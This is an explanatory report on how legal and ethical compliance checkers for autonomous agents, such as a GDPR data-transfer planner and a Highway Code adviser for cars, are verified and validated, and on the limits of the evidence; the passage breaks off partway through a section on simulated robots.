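# Whether legal and ethical compliance architectures for autonomous agents can be validated in real deployments

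## What does it mean to validate a compliance-checking agent?

Some autonomous agents, meaning programs or robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of a task, check their plans against legal and ethical rules before they act. For example, a company that recommends jobs might store its users' personal data on several servers, most of them in the European Union and one outside, and use an agent to move the data between them so that a program can compute the recommendations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits where personal data may go and for what purpose. Before each transfer, the agent checks the type of data, the location of the receiving server and what the user has consented to, and it drops any plan that would break the rules. *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) models this case with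 four servers and a single user.

A *norm* is a legal or ethical rule that obliges, forbids or permits an action. The GDPR's limits on transfers are legal norms, while a preference for the more secure of two servers is an ethical one. An agent has a *compliance architecture* if a separate component tests its actions or plans against encoded norms. The data-transfer case has two such components. The *legal checker* rejects plans that break a legal norm, and the *ethical checker* ranks the remaining plans by ethical criteria. For example, it might rank a route that stays inside the EU above another lawful route. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and set out the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is implicit because it keeps passengers safe through careful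 engineering and has no ethical rule in its program. An explicit agent contains ethical rules that a person can find and read.

An agent faces a *dilemma* when every available action breaks some norm or sacrifices some value. Suppose the server holding a user's data is failing, the only working backup is outside the EU, and the user never agreed to a transfer abroad. Moving the data breaks a norm, and leaving it there destroys something the user needs. A legal checker that can only reject plans will block the transfer, and the data will be lost.

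To score an agent, someone has to decide the right answer for each case, known as the *ground truth*. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025) tested a checker for Japan's privacy law in *Multi-agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*. They wrote 200 cases and labelled each one compliant or non-compliant, including 50 that were deliberately ambiguous. Lawyers may disagree about what a law requires, in which case an agent can lose marks for an answer that some lawyers would accept.

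### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which shows that a system does what its specification says, from *validation*, which shows that the specification and the system are right for the situations in which people will use it. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA ties verification to the "shall" statements in a specification, each of which needs objective evidence, and validation to the system's behaviour in its intended environment. NASA also describes products that pass verification but fail validation.

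Verification of a compliance architecture can be very thorough. In *model checking*, a program searches every possible execution of a model for one that breaks a stated property. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports the use of model checking on ETHAN, an agent that ranks plans by the ethical principles they would violate. The check showed that ETHAN obeyed its policy even in dilemmas, choosing a plan that violated a principle only when every other plan was worse by the policy's ordering. Validation would have to determine whether that ordering was a good one.

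There is a second limit, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, express in logic. The safety property one would like to prove is

□ ¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not": nothing bad ever happens. What they prove instead is

□ **B**<sub>agent</sub> ¬bad

where **B** marks a belief, that is, information the agent holds and which may be wrong. At all future moments, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. They chose the weaker property on purpose. A proof about the world needs a model of the world, and the assumptions in that model are easy to bury. A proof about choices can run through every combination of incoming information and hold whatever the sensors report. The price, as they state plainly, is that the guarantee covers the system's decisions and leaves out its external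 effects.

If the data-transfer agent's specification forbids sending personal data to a server listed as outside the EU without the user's consent, the agent can pass verification and still break the law. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) fined TikTok €530 million after an inquiry into transfers of European users' data to China. The case did not involve a checking agent, but it shows how a specification can miss a transfer. The decision concerned remote access, so data can count as transferred when someone abroad opens it, even if no copy moves between servers. An agent whose specification covers only server-to-server copies would not check that access.

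A compliance check can also fail because the facts it relies on are wrong. TikTok told the inquiry throughout that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that in April 2025 the company informed the regulator that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been stored there. TikTok said it would appeal against the fine, and the Irish Data Protection Commission opened a separate inquiry into the storage that July. An agent that takes server locations from mistaken company records will apply a correct rule to a false fact, and its logs will show no error.

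### Four places where a deployed agent can fail

The rules may be *encoded wrongly*. For example, a programmer might leave out an exception or treat consent to analysis as consent to transfer. Law is written in natural language, but a checker needs formal rules, so a person or a program has to translate. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) judged it hopeless to expect the algorithms of the time to turn existing standards into a clean and complete formal specification.

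The agent may *perceive the facts wrongly*. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much this can reduce compliance. They simulated a robot arm pushing a cube across a grid of nine cells, with the middle cell normally off limits. The arm's software had to estimate the cube's position from camera images and predict where each push would leave it. In 64.7% of 400 runs, no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell. When the researchers gave the same planner and the same rules the true positions from the simulator, the figure rose to 93%, so most of the violations came from errors about the cube's position rather than from the rules.

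The checker may *compute the check wrongly*. In a symbolic checker this would be a programming bug, but in one built from language models it is a routine risk, because the model may misjudge a case even when it has the relevant facts. The best system that Nguyen and colleagues tested agreed with their labels 72% of the time, though it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model.

Finally, the agent may *carry out the action wrongly*. In the planner that Hayashi and colleagues describe, a transfer removes the data from the sending server, but the steps they list for executing a transfer include copying the data and not deleting it. A deployed system with that mismatch would leave personal data on a server where the agent's records show none.

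Most published tests of these architectures use a *hand-built scenario*, a test case whose facts, events and expected result the researchers set themselves. For the data-transfer agent, they would enter that the file contains personal data, that the user has consented to job recommendations, and that the second server is outside the EU, then see whether the checker gives the expected verdict. Such a test is good at catching errors of computation. It catches errors of encoding only if whoever writes the expected answers reads the law independently of whoever wrote the rules. If one person does both, any misreading affects both the rules and the expected answers, so the test still passes. The test cannot catch errors of perception, because the agent perceives nothing. It can catch errors of execution only if it also runs the software that moves the data, and then only those caused by faults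 in that software.

Telling the four apart after a failure requires records. Waldner and colleagues' system logs every decision with the rule that fired, the facts behind it and the verdict. The researchers compared this log with the simulator's record of where the cube was. One rule required the arm to push the cube out of the middle cell if it had strayed there. The rule fired 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the cell. In a deployment, there is no simulator to record what actually happened, so someone has to collect that information.

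### A ladder of evidence

Tests differ in how much of the real world they include. Six steps cover most of the ground.

| Step | What becomes real | What the researchers still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built scenario | The checker's rules and reasoning | Facts, events and the right answer |
| Automated simulation | Chains of consequences, and situations nobody wrote one by one | The simulated world and how often things happen in it |
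| Hardware with mocked perception | Machines, networks, delays and the effects of an action | The facts from which the agent reasons |
| Real robot in a laboratory | The agent's own sensing | The room, the task and the people's roles |
| Supervised field trial | The place, the bystanders and the law in force there | A supervisor who can step in, and the choice of when and where to run |
| Ordinary operation | Unselected users, neglect, misuse and change over time | Only the means of recording what happened |

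*Mocked perception* means feeding the agent prepared facts in place of what its sensors would report. The names of the steps suit robots, but a software agent can go through similar ones. After the hand-typed scenario, the job company could generate thousands of imaginary networks in which servers fail and users withdraw consent. It could then run the agent on real servers with a hand-written list of their locations, and after that on a test network with dummy data, where the agent has to find the locations itself. A field trial would use real users' data, with a data protection officer able to stop each transfer. Finally, the agent would run without the officer supervising its transfers.

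Some experiments fall between two steps. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), real robots moved around an arena while an external tracking system streamed the positions of robots and targets to the computer controlling the robots. The experiment therefore did not test whether a robot could work out those positions with its own sensors.

More realistic tests usually cover fewer cases, a trade-off that Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) describe in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Model checking covers every state of a simplified model, while simulation samples the states of a more detailed one. Experiments with a real robot are the most realistic, but they often need human volunteers, safety assessments and expensive equipment, so researchers can run few of them. Webster and colleagues used all three methods to test a robot handing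 an object to a person. When the results disagreed, the fault could be in the robot's design, the formal model or the way they had written the requirement, and they revised these until the results agreed. Simulations are therefore still useful when laboratory trials are possible, but they don't remove the need for physical tests. Waldner and colleagues, whose robot arm exists only in simulation, write that physical deployment will be critical for finding the failures that occur in the real world.

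Even the top step, checking the logs of real runs, is incomplete. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* points out that such checks can show that those runs met the requirements, but not that other possible runs would. How strong this evidence is depends on how many *opportunities* the logs contain, meaning occasions on which a given norm applies and could be broken. A month without an unlawful transfer is weak evidence of compliance if the agent only once had personal data to send abroad.

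### Three kinds of validity

A test result can be accurate and still fail to support the conclusion someone draws from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes this problem with terms from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, and three of those terms also apply to compliance.

- *Internal validity* is the degree to which the thing credited with a result really caused it. If unlawful transfers fall after the job company installs its checker, but the company also closed its server outside the EU that week, the checker may have done nothing.
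- *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds in other settings. An agent that behaves lawfully with four servers and one user may not do so with four thousand servers, some of them missing from the list.
- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is supposed to measure. The share of unlawful plans that a checker rejects is a poor measure of compliance, because a checker that rejects everything gets full marks.

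That last example is close to a real one. The simpler of the two systems that Nguyen and colleagues compared caught every clear violation but gave the right answer on only 16% of the clearly lawful cases.

Internal validity is easiest to establish at the bottom of the ladder, where researchers can run the same cases with and without the checker. Waldner and colleagues did this and found that the arm obeyed 5.9 times as often with the legal layer as without it. A company cannot easily make the same comparison, because it would have to repeat the same month of business. External validity generally improves higher up the ladder, where the test setting is more like the place of use.

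Construct validity does not improve automatically at any step. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which applies similar terms to tests of AI agents, also lists content validity, which is whether a test covers all the relevant aspects of the thing under study. A trial of the data-transfer agent that watched server-to-server copies but ignored remote access would lack content validity, however many real users took part. Scoring raises the same difficulty. Waldner and colleagues rescored one set of 400 runs under different readings of the rule against the middle cell. The arm obeyed in 94.8% of runs if only the centre of the cube counts, but in 65.5% if the cube's whole footprint counts. Repeating the test with a physical robot and cube would not settle which figure to use.

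## How do legal and ethical checkers work, and how have they been tested?

The agent that moves a job company's user data between servers belongs to a line of designs by the computer scientist Hisashi Hayashi and his colleagues. They published the architecture in 2023 without measurements. Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025) tested it on a larger network in eight scenarios and reported timings in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*.

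Both versions split the work among four programs: a planner, a legal checker, an ethical checker and an action executor. In earlier work, Hayashi and Satoh wrote the norms into the planner, with legal norms as preconditions of tasks and ethical norms as costs. They later separated the programs because each one needs different specialists. Someone who knows data protection law can then write the legal checker without knowing how the planner searches for routes, and a company can use a different legal checker in each country.

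The programs work together in a cycle:

1. The planner builds the cheapest plan it can find. It starts from an abstract task, such as delivering recommendations to a user, and breaks it into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain, such as "transfer this dataset from node 1 to node 4".
2. The legal checker examines every action in the plan. A single unlawful action is enough for it to reject the whole plan.
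3. The planner builds the next cheapest plan and submits that one too. This continues until it has a set number of legal plans or runs out of plans.
4. The ethical checker ranks the legal plans and returns the best one.
5. The executor carries out the actions one at a time. It reports the results to the planner, along with any changes it notices, such as a server going down.
6. If a change makes the plan invalid or too expensive, the planner makes new plans and sends them through both checkers again.

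This design treats legal norms as hard constraints, which the agent must not violate even to reduce costs. Ethical norms are soft constraints, which the agent should satisfy as far as it can.

### Inside the legal checker

For each action, the 2023 version of the legal checker checks in turn whether the data are personal, whether the GDPR applies, and whether the action is a transfer. For a transfer, it then checks the destination's region and whether the user has consented to a transfer for that purpose. For any other processing, it checks only consent.

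Hayashi and colleagues worked through one case by hand. The planner had to choose between two datasets, two programs for generating recommendations, two servers for the route to the processing node and two for the route back, which gave 16 possible plans. The user had not consented to the second dataset being used for recommendations, so the legal checker removed the eight plans that used it. Four of the remaining eight send the user's data through the one server outside the EU. The checker allows them because the user agreed to the transfer, which is correct only if the encoded rule matches the GDPR.

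The 2025 legal checker is written in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. Hayashi and colleagues chose it partly because it handles legal exceptions well, through *negation as failure*. If the program can't prove that an exception applies, it treats the exception as not applying. This suits law, where a general rule often holds unless something displaces it, but it also makes the verdict depend on complete records. For example, if a programmer encodes a user's objection as an exception but nobody enters the objection in the database, the checker will let the transfer through.

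### Inside the ethical checker

The ethical checker has to combine several rankings into one. In the 2023 version, six norms each rank the plans, and all six count equally. They favour using fewer categories of data, using less sensitive data, staying inside the EU, using secure servers, using less busy servers, and using less biased programs. A voting method called Copeland's rule then compares the plans in pairs. For plans *a* and *b*,

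r(a, b) = 1 if more norms prefer *a* to *b* than prefer *b* to *a*; ½ if the numbers are equal; 0 otherwise.

A plan's score is the sum of its results against the other plans, and the plan with the highest score wins. For example, plan 1 uses a server inside the EU in both directions, while plan 2 sends the results back through the server outside the EU. Plan 1 does better on region and security, plan 2 does better on how busy the servers are, and they tie on the other three norms, so plan 1 wins two to one. It also beats the other six plans, for a total of 7 points. No other plan scores more than 5.

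The 2025 version drops equal weights and puts its six criteria in strict order:

1. technical safety, meaning the safety level of the servers
2. data sensitivity, meaning how many sensitive categories of data the plan moves and processes
3. bias in the recommendation program
4. efficiency, meaning how busy the servers are
5. regulatory protection, meaning whether the data stay in the EU
6. data parsimony, meaning how many items of data the plan uses in total

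The checker compares plans one criterion at a time, moving to the next only if the plans tie. Safety ranks above location, so a very safe server outside the EU always beats a moderately safe one inside it, as long as both routes are legal. Hayashi and colleagues say they chose a strict order for simplicity, and they don't claim that this order is the correct one. The design also allows criteria of equal rank.

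The ethical checker only ranks the plans it receives, so it picks the best one even if all of them are bad. It receives only the lowest-cost legal plans, up to a maximum of 16 in the experiments, so a slower, higher-cost route that would have ranked first may never reach it. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that on a larger map the planner may need to select plans by criteria other than cost.

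### The base case

The simplest of the eight scenarios is the *base case*, in which nothing changes while the agent works. The network has seven nodes, with these attributes:

| Node | Occupancy | Safety level | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Medium | Outside the EU |
| 2 | Normal | Medium | Inside the EU |
| 3 | Busy | Medium | Inside the EU |
| 4 | Busy | High | Inside the EU |
| 5 | Normal | High | Inside the EU |
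| 6 | Busy | Low | Outside the EU |
| 7 | Normal | High | Outside the EU |

Node 1 holds eight items of a user's personal data, labelled du11 to du18, each from a different category. The user allows the company to take seven of the items out of the EU but forbids it from taking du14. Node 4 runs three recommendation programs, and each needs data from a different set of categories. The agent's job is to load the data, produce recommendations and deliver them to node 7, which is outside the EU.

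The planner proposes plans with different data and routes, and the legal checker rejects every plan that uses du14, because the result would reach node 7. This rules out the first program, the only one that needs du14's category. The ethical checker chooses from the remaining plans, and the agent goes from node 1 to node 4, then node 7, without du14, which is correct given the facts in the database.

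However, the table puts node 1, which holds du14, outside the EU. If the table is right, the data that the user wanted kept in the EU had already left it before the agent did anything. The table entry is probably a mistake, because Hayashi and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that nodes 1 and 3 have the same attributes except for how busy they are, which would put node 1 inside the EU.

Running the base case would not reveal the mistake, because the checker rejects the plan whether or not node 1 is in the EU. Node 1's location determines only whether du14 enters the EU or is already inside it on the way to node 4. Either way, du14 leaves the EU on the way to node 7. The ethical ranking would not reveal the mistake either, since every plan starts from node 1. In another scenario, the agent has to choose between node 1 and node 3 as a stop along the way. The two tie on safety, and node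 1 ranks higher on efficiency, so the checker chooses it without reaching the criterion about the EU.

A different scenario could expose it, such as one where the agent had to process du14 at node 4 and send the result back to node 1. That plan would be lawful only if node 1 were in the EU, so a researcher who had worked out the expected answer independently would notice a wrong verdict. But this would only reveal a mismatch between the database and what the researchers had in mind, because node 1 exists only as a database entry and, unlike a real company's server, has no true location to check.

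The legal checker also does not flag du14 being at node 1 in the first place, because it checks the actions in a plan, and keeping data where they already are is not an action. An agent of this kind could pass every check while leaving personal data on a server that should never have held them.

### Eight scenarios and what they measured

The other seven scenarios each introduce one or two changes while the agent is working. Hayashi and colleagues used them to compare three ways of connecting the planner to the checkers. The three differ in how they handle *fluents*, facts that can change, such as whether a server is active or whether a user has given permission.

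In *default mode*, the checkers request a fluent's value from the planner every time they need it, and the agent repeats its planning and checks after every action. In *subscription mode*, each checker declares in advance which fluents affect its norms and keeps its own copy of them. The agent skips the checks after a successful action if none of those fluents has changed. In *all-subscription mode*, the checkers subscribe to every fluent, so they don't need to query the planner, but almost every action changes a fluent and triggers new checks.

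The table gives the results for the default and subscription modes. An interaction is an exchange between the planner and a checker.

| What changes | What the agent does | CPU time in seconds (default / subscription) | Interactions (default / subscription) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | Keeps its plan | 1.38 / 0.46 | 16,916 / 25 |
| Node 1 goes down | Goes through node 3 | 2.38 / 1.32 | 46,038 / 35 |
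| Node 1 goes down, then recovers | Goes out through node 3 and back through node 1 | 2.83 / 1.60 | 50,357 / 51 |
| Node 1 becomes busy and node 3 becomes free | Goes through node 3 | 2.31 / 1.15 | 24,617 / 35 |
| Node 7's safety level drops to low | Delivers through node 3 instead of node 7 | 2.71 / 1.32 | 32,760 / 43 |
| A user bars one item from leaving the EU | Uses a different dataset | 3.40 / 0.83 | 41,069 / 47 |
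| The user then bars a second item | Changes the dataset again | 86.02 / 49.70 | 92,655 / 73 |
| A user bars an item, then node 7's safety level drops | Changes the dataset, then the route | 19.35 / 11.01 | 60,612 / 107 |

With each scenario weighted equally, subscription mode used an average of 48% as much CPU time as default mode. Hayashi and colleagues report that it needed 0.13% as many interactions on average, though the ratios in their table average 0.12%. Subscription mode saved proportionally less CPU time in the slowest scenarios, so its total CPU time across all scenarios was 56% of default mode's.

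These times understate the benefit of reducing interactions because all the programs ran on a single MacBook Air, where messages between them took almost no time. If the checkers ran on separate servers and each interaction took ten milliseconds, the 92,655 interactions in the slowest scenario would add about 15 minutes, while the 73 in subscription mode would add less than a second.

In that scenario, the agent's CPU time in default mode also rose from 3.4 seconds when the user barred one item to 86 seconds when the user barred a second. One likely reason is that the two bans leave only one of the three recommendation programs usable, so the planner has to build and discard many low-cost plans before it finds legal ones. Even in subscription mode, the agent needed almost 50 seconds on a network of seven nodes. A user on a real network could withdraw another permission in that time.

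In subscription mode, if a programmer forgets to subscribe the legal checker to a relevant fluent, the checker will miss the change and the agent may continue with a plan that has become unlawful. Hayashi and colleagues stress that the programs need consistent, up-to-date information, but their results compare the modes only on time and interactions. They don't report whether all three modes chose the same plan every time, which would have been a simple test for this kind of error.

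Outsiders also can't easily check whether the chosen plans were the right ones. In the scenario where the user bars one item, the agent starts out with the five items that the third recommendation program needs. Yet the ethical checker's criteria should favour the first program, because the published tables show that both use one sensitive category and the first has a lower bias level (2 against 3). This mismatch need not be a mistake, since Hayashi and colleagues changed some parameters between scenarios, and the cap on the number of plans may have kept the first program out of the ranking. Without a list of those changes, readers can't tell whether the ethical checker was at fault or its input had changed.

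The experiments measured efficiency. No lawyer judged whether the plans complied with the GDPR, and the results include no error rate. An error rate would have meant little anyway, because the researchers chose all eight situations themselves instead of drawing them from logs of real transfers or from users or companies. Hayashi and colleagues state that their paper does not cover the efficiency of the individual modules or their expressiveness, meaning how much of the law and of ethics a checker's language can capture. It therefore remains open whether the legal checker could represent the GDPR's requirements in full.

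### How typical is this?

Testing of this kind has been common in *machine ethics*, the field that tries to build ethical behaviour into machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose survey from 2020 is the fullest count of that earlier work, sorted evaluations into four groups:

- A *test* compares the machine's decisions with a ground truth, which may come from ordinary people, experts or laws.
- A *proof* shows by model checking or logical argument that the machine meets a specification.
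- An *informal evaluation* presents a few example scenarios, or reports that the results look reasonable.
- Some papers contain no evaluation at all.

More than half of the surveyed authors evaluated their systems informally or not at all. The rest were split about evenly between tests and proofs. Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically, so for the others a person had to prepare the facts before the system could reason about them. By these categories, the data-transfer scenarios are an informal evaluation of compliance and a more systematic measurement of speed.

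Even a formal test depends on a good ground truth. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that moral opinion differs between cultures, that experts in ethics disagree, and that the law is silent on most everyday moral questions. Lying is usually legal, for example, but people would object to a machine that lied to them constantly. Their table lists only four systems as tested against laws, and two of those follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics or very similar rules. A legal checker for data transfers has a better ground truth than most of these machines, because it can be compared with a real statute and lawyers could label the cases.

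In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) compared ten systems in more detail and found a similar pattern. Researchers had evaluated three with users and five in simulation, including two evaluated both ways. The other four had neither kind of evaluation, although the designers of one, the aircraft agent ETHAN, had verified it by model checking. Nallur found that the most common way to evaluate such a machine was to give it an ethical dilemma. He also found that other people could download six of the ten systems and check them for themselves.

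More recent work has not settled on shared tests either. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research on agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and found that different teams rarely used the same test setting. The teams generally compared their agents with ones that had no ethical component, which can show that adding ethics changes behaviour but not which of two approaches works better. Many of the settings were grid worlds, simple maps made of squares, in which some squares were forbidden or agents had to share resources. In two papers, an agent learned to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, where eating the ghosts counted as unethical. One team used a game in which an agent that finds rubbish in its path has to bin it instead of throwing it at other agents.

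Vishwanath and colleagues describe only two of the 35 entries in the review's table of test settings as sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. They found it hard to see how the tasks in many of the grid worlds involved ethics rather than just avoiding forbidden states. A robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes, for example, is learning preferences, and a good score is only weak evidence that it would respect a moral norm. They concluded that systematically evaluating and benchmarking such agents remained an open problem.

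In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) studied a planning agent with explicit norms that has to handle both hard and soft constraints. They compared a version that treats ethics as duties with one that weighs consequences, using what they describe as a simple domain.

### Why researchers start with example scenarios

A new architecture can fail for reasons unrelated to the content of the law. For example, a change in a user's permission might never reach the legal checker, or the planner might continue with a plan that the checker has since rejected. Short scenarios are a good first test for such faults because the researchers know exactly what changed and what should happen next. In a live system, a server failure, a busy network and a withdrawn permission could coincide, making it harder to tell which one the agent had mishandled. Live testing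 would also put real users' data at risk while the software was still full of bugs.

The scenarios of Hayashi and colleagues cover these connections fairly well. They include a server failure, changes in cost, safety and permission, and combinations of some of these. The experiments also fit the paper's main claim that the programs can work together efficiently. If lawyers later wrote a better legal checker with the same interface, the case for subscribing to fluents instead of requesting them each time would still hold, though the size of the efficiency gain would change. As evidence of compliance, the scenarios show only that the agent responded to its encoded norms in eight situations its designers chose.

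Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that informal evaluation may be justified when researchers are mainly developing a theory, or when nobody agrees on the right answers. A few examples give a first indication of what a system can do, but they can't cover every situation. At the time of their survey, the field had no benchmarks and few datasets, so a team that wanted to test its system properly would often have had to create the test itself.

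Nallur also notes that large user studies are expensive, and he treats simulation as a first level of evaluation. He describes one series of healthcare systems that went further, starting in 2006 with software that gave advice on medical dilemmas and leading by 2019 to a system running on a healthcare robot. Nallur suggests that moving from software to simulated robots and then to real ones could remove ethical "bugs" before deployment.

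Example scenarios can also help a small field agree on what to test. An earlier version of the 2025 paper appeared at a 2024 workshop on AI compliance, which accepted all six submissions it received. The organisers, Satoh, Bourgne and colleagues (2024), asked for use cases to give researchers common problems to investigate. If several teams ran their checkers on the same seven-node network, they could at least compare answers and would probably find slips like the one about node 1.

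The next step does not require a live network. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend collecting typical cases from a domain, together with answers that experts in that domain agree on. For the data-transfer agent, several data protection lawyers could label a few hundred descriptions of transfers without seeing the checker's rules, and researchers could then count how often the checker agrees with the lawyers. Nguyen and colleagues came close to this with their 200 cases, but they supplied the labels themselves.

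## What can dilemmas, larger simulations and formal proofs establish?

Expert labels work only where the experts agree. In the failing server case, data protection lawyers might agree that moving the data abroad would break the law but disagree about whether the agent should do it. Researchers have often tested ethical machines on dilemmas of this kind. Others have run agents through thousands of simulated situations, or tried to prove mathematically that an agent's choices always comply with its norms.

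### Dilemmas

A dilemma can show how an agent orders its norms. Suppose one data-transfer agent prioritizes a user's consent over preserving the data, and another does the reverse. While the servers work, both agents can satisfy both norms, so they may behave identically for years. A single test in which a server is failing, and the data can only be saved by moving it without consent, would show which norm each agent puts first.

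It is hard to say which agent has passed a test based on moral dilemmas. The best-known dilemmas come from philosophy, such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers simplify these cases to see which features of a situation change people's judgement. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using them to validate the decisions of autonomous vehicles ignores that purpose and could have catastrophic consequences. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) adds that a benchmark scores answers against a correct one, which a moral dilemma lacks by design.

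The same paper argues that if there are no objective moral facts, no ethical benchmark has a ground truth. This argument is weaker against a legal checker, because legislators and courts settle many legal questions whether or not moral facts exist. But the law can forbid every option in a dilemma without specifying which one to take.

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* also raises a practical objection, that dilemmas about self-driving cars are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. In a trolley-style case, the driver knows who will die under each option. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2015) points out that automated vehicles sometimes detect objects that don't exist and miss ones that do. They also can't easily tell how many people are in the next car or how much harm a manoeuvre will cause. A car's software could therefore resolve a written dilemma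 acceptably but fail to recognise the same dilemma on the road.

*From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing common sense instead. When people pass a driving test, society presumes that they will also behave sensibly in situations the test didn't cover. Automated vehicles don't get that presumption, and De Freitas and colleagues think they probably shouldn't, so their common sense has to be tested. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, the aim is driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, but these criteria apply to every ordinary journey, whereas few drivers ever face a trolley problem.

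Some researchers defend dilemmas as benchmarks. Their best reply is that a test can have a right answer even when the dilemma has none, because the developer can declare in advance what the agent should do and the tester can check whether it does. Alves, Dennis and Fisher describe a design that would allow this in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*. An ethical agent advises a self-driving car by giving its plans 10 points for keeping road users safe, 10 for keeping passengers safe and 9 for obeying the traffic rules. In one example, the car has a green light but a pedestrian is hurrying across the junction. Safety outscores the traffic rules by 10 to 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. In the other example, there is also a car close behind, and the two plans tie at 10, so the ethical agent tells the human driver to take over.

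A tester can check for that handover without knowing whether braking or driving on would have been right. The check doesn't establish whether a person could take over in time with a pedestrian already in the road. Alves and colleagues had not yet built the system.

Some responses to a dilemma are also wrong by any standard. If copying the user's data to one foreign server is enough to save it, copying it to three breaks the norm more often for no benefit. An agent that changes its answer when the user's name changes also has a fault, whichever answer is better. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas have some appropriate uses in machine ethics, and testing for such faults seems to be a good candidate.

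This reply works only for tests of whether an agent follows a policy, and someone still has to choose the policy. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking stakeholders for their values, an obvious way to choose one, is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. A set of dilemmas also cannot show how often an agent complies in its daily work, because it does not include that work.

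### A driving test in a grid world

Simulation can include ordinary situations as well as hard ones. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) built RoTRA, a program that gives an autonomous car the rules of the UK Highway Code that apply at any moment. They went through all 307 rules by hand and left out those that make no sense for an autonomous car, such as the rule against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. They split some of the remaining rules and ended up with 313 rules in Prolog.

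The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, its intentions and a context, which is either standard driving or an emergency. A rule *r* applies in a situation *s* when

beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*), intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*) and context(*r*) = context(*s*)

A rule applies only if the car has reported everything that the rule mentions. RoTRA then returns the actions attached to every applicable rule. It labels an action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. Unlike a legal checker, RoTRA can't reject a plan, and the car makes the final decision.

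Collenette and colleagues tested this advice with simple simulated cars on a grid of cells, where each car could see only the cells near it. One car, the "reactive" agent, did everything RoTRA advised. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" actions and otherwise drove as fast as it could. They observed both in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Reactive agent | Morally bankrupt agent |
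|---|---|---|
| Passing a traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
| Overtaking a slow car | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
| Turning right across traffic | Waits for a gap, then turns | Turns in front of oncoming traffic |

A third agent also asked for advice about the situation it predicted would come next, but it behaved the same as the reactive one. Collenette and colleagues suggest that such scenarios could form a virtual driving test, which the reactive agent would pass and the morally bankrupt one would fail.

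The test detected a fault that the researchers had planted. This is useful because it shows that the test could distinguish the good driver from the bad one, which the traffic light alone would not have done. But the test didn't reveal anything unexpected about either car. The simulated cars also gave RoTRA accurate information about their situation. Collenette and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, which real sensors or a dishonest manufacturer could violate.

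The right turn raises a problem that better scores would not solve. Collenette and colleagues say the morally bankrupt agent drives legally, strictly speaking. Elsewhere, though, they treat the turn as a violation of two of RoTRA's "must" actions, driving with care and attention and being considerate to others. If it was a violation, an agent built to obey every "must" broke two of them because nobody had defined what care and consideration require at a junction. Collenette and colleagues leave that definition outside the scope of their paper.

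The three scenarios also can't reveal mistakes in rules they don't use. For example, the Highway Code says that drivers *may* use fog lights when visibility is seriously reduced, but the encoded rule is that the car *should*, and no scenario includes fog.

### Thousands of runs on a bridge

A computer can run a simulated world thousands of times. Dargasz (2025) did this with a delivery robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. The robot has to carry a package across a river on a narrow bridge. People also walk around the map. They sometimes fall into the water, and the robot can knock them off the bridge if it collides with them. It is therefore obliged to rescue people from the water and to avoid pushing anyone in.

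The robot's reasoning unit learns these obligations from a "moral judge", a program that corrects the robot when it neglects one. The judge also teaches it to put rescue first when it can't satisfy both. Separate neural networks learn how to deliver the package, how to reach someone in the water and which moves would push someone off the bridge. The third network blocks those moves unless a rescue takes priority.

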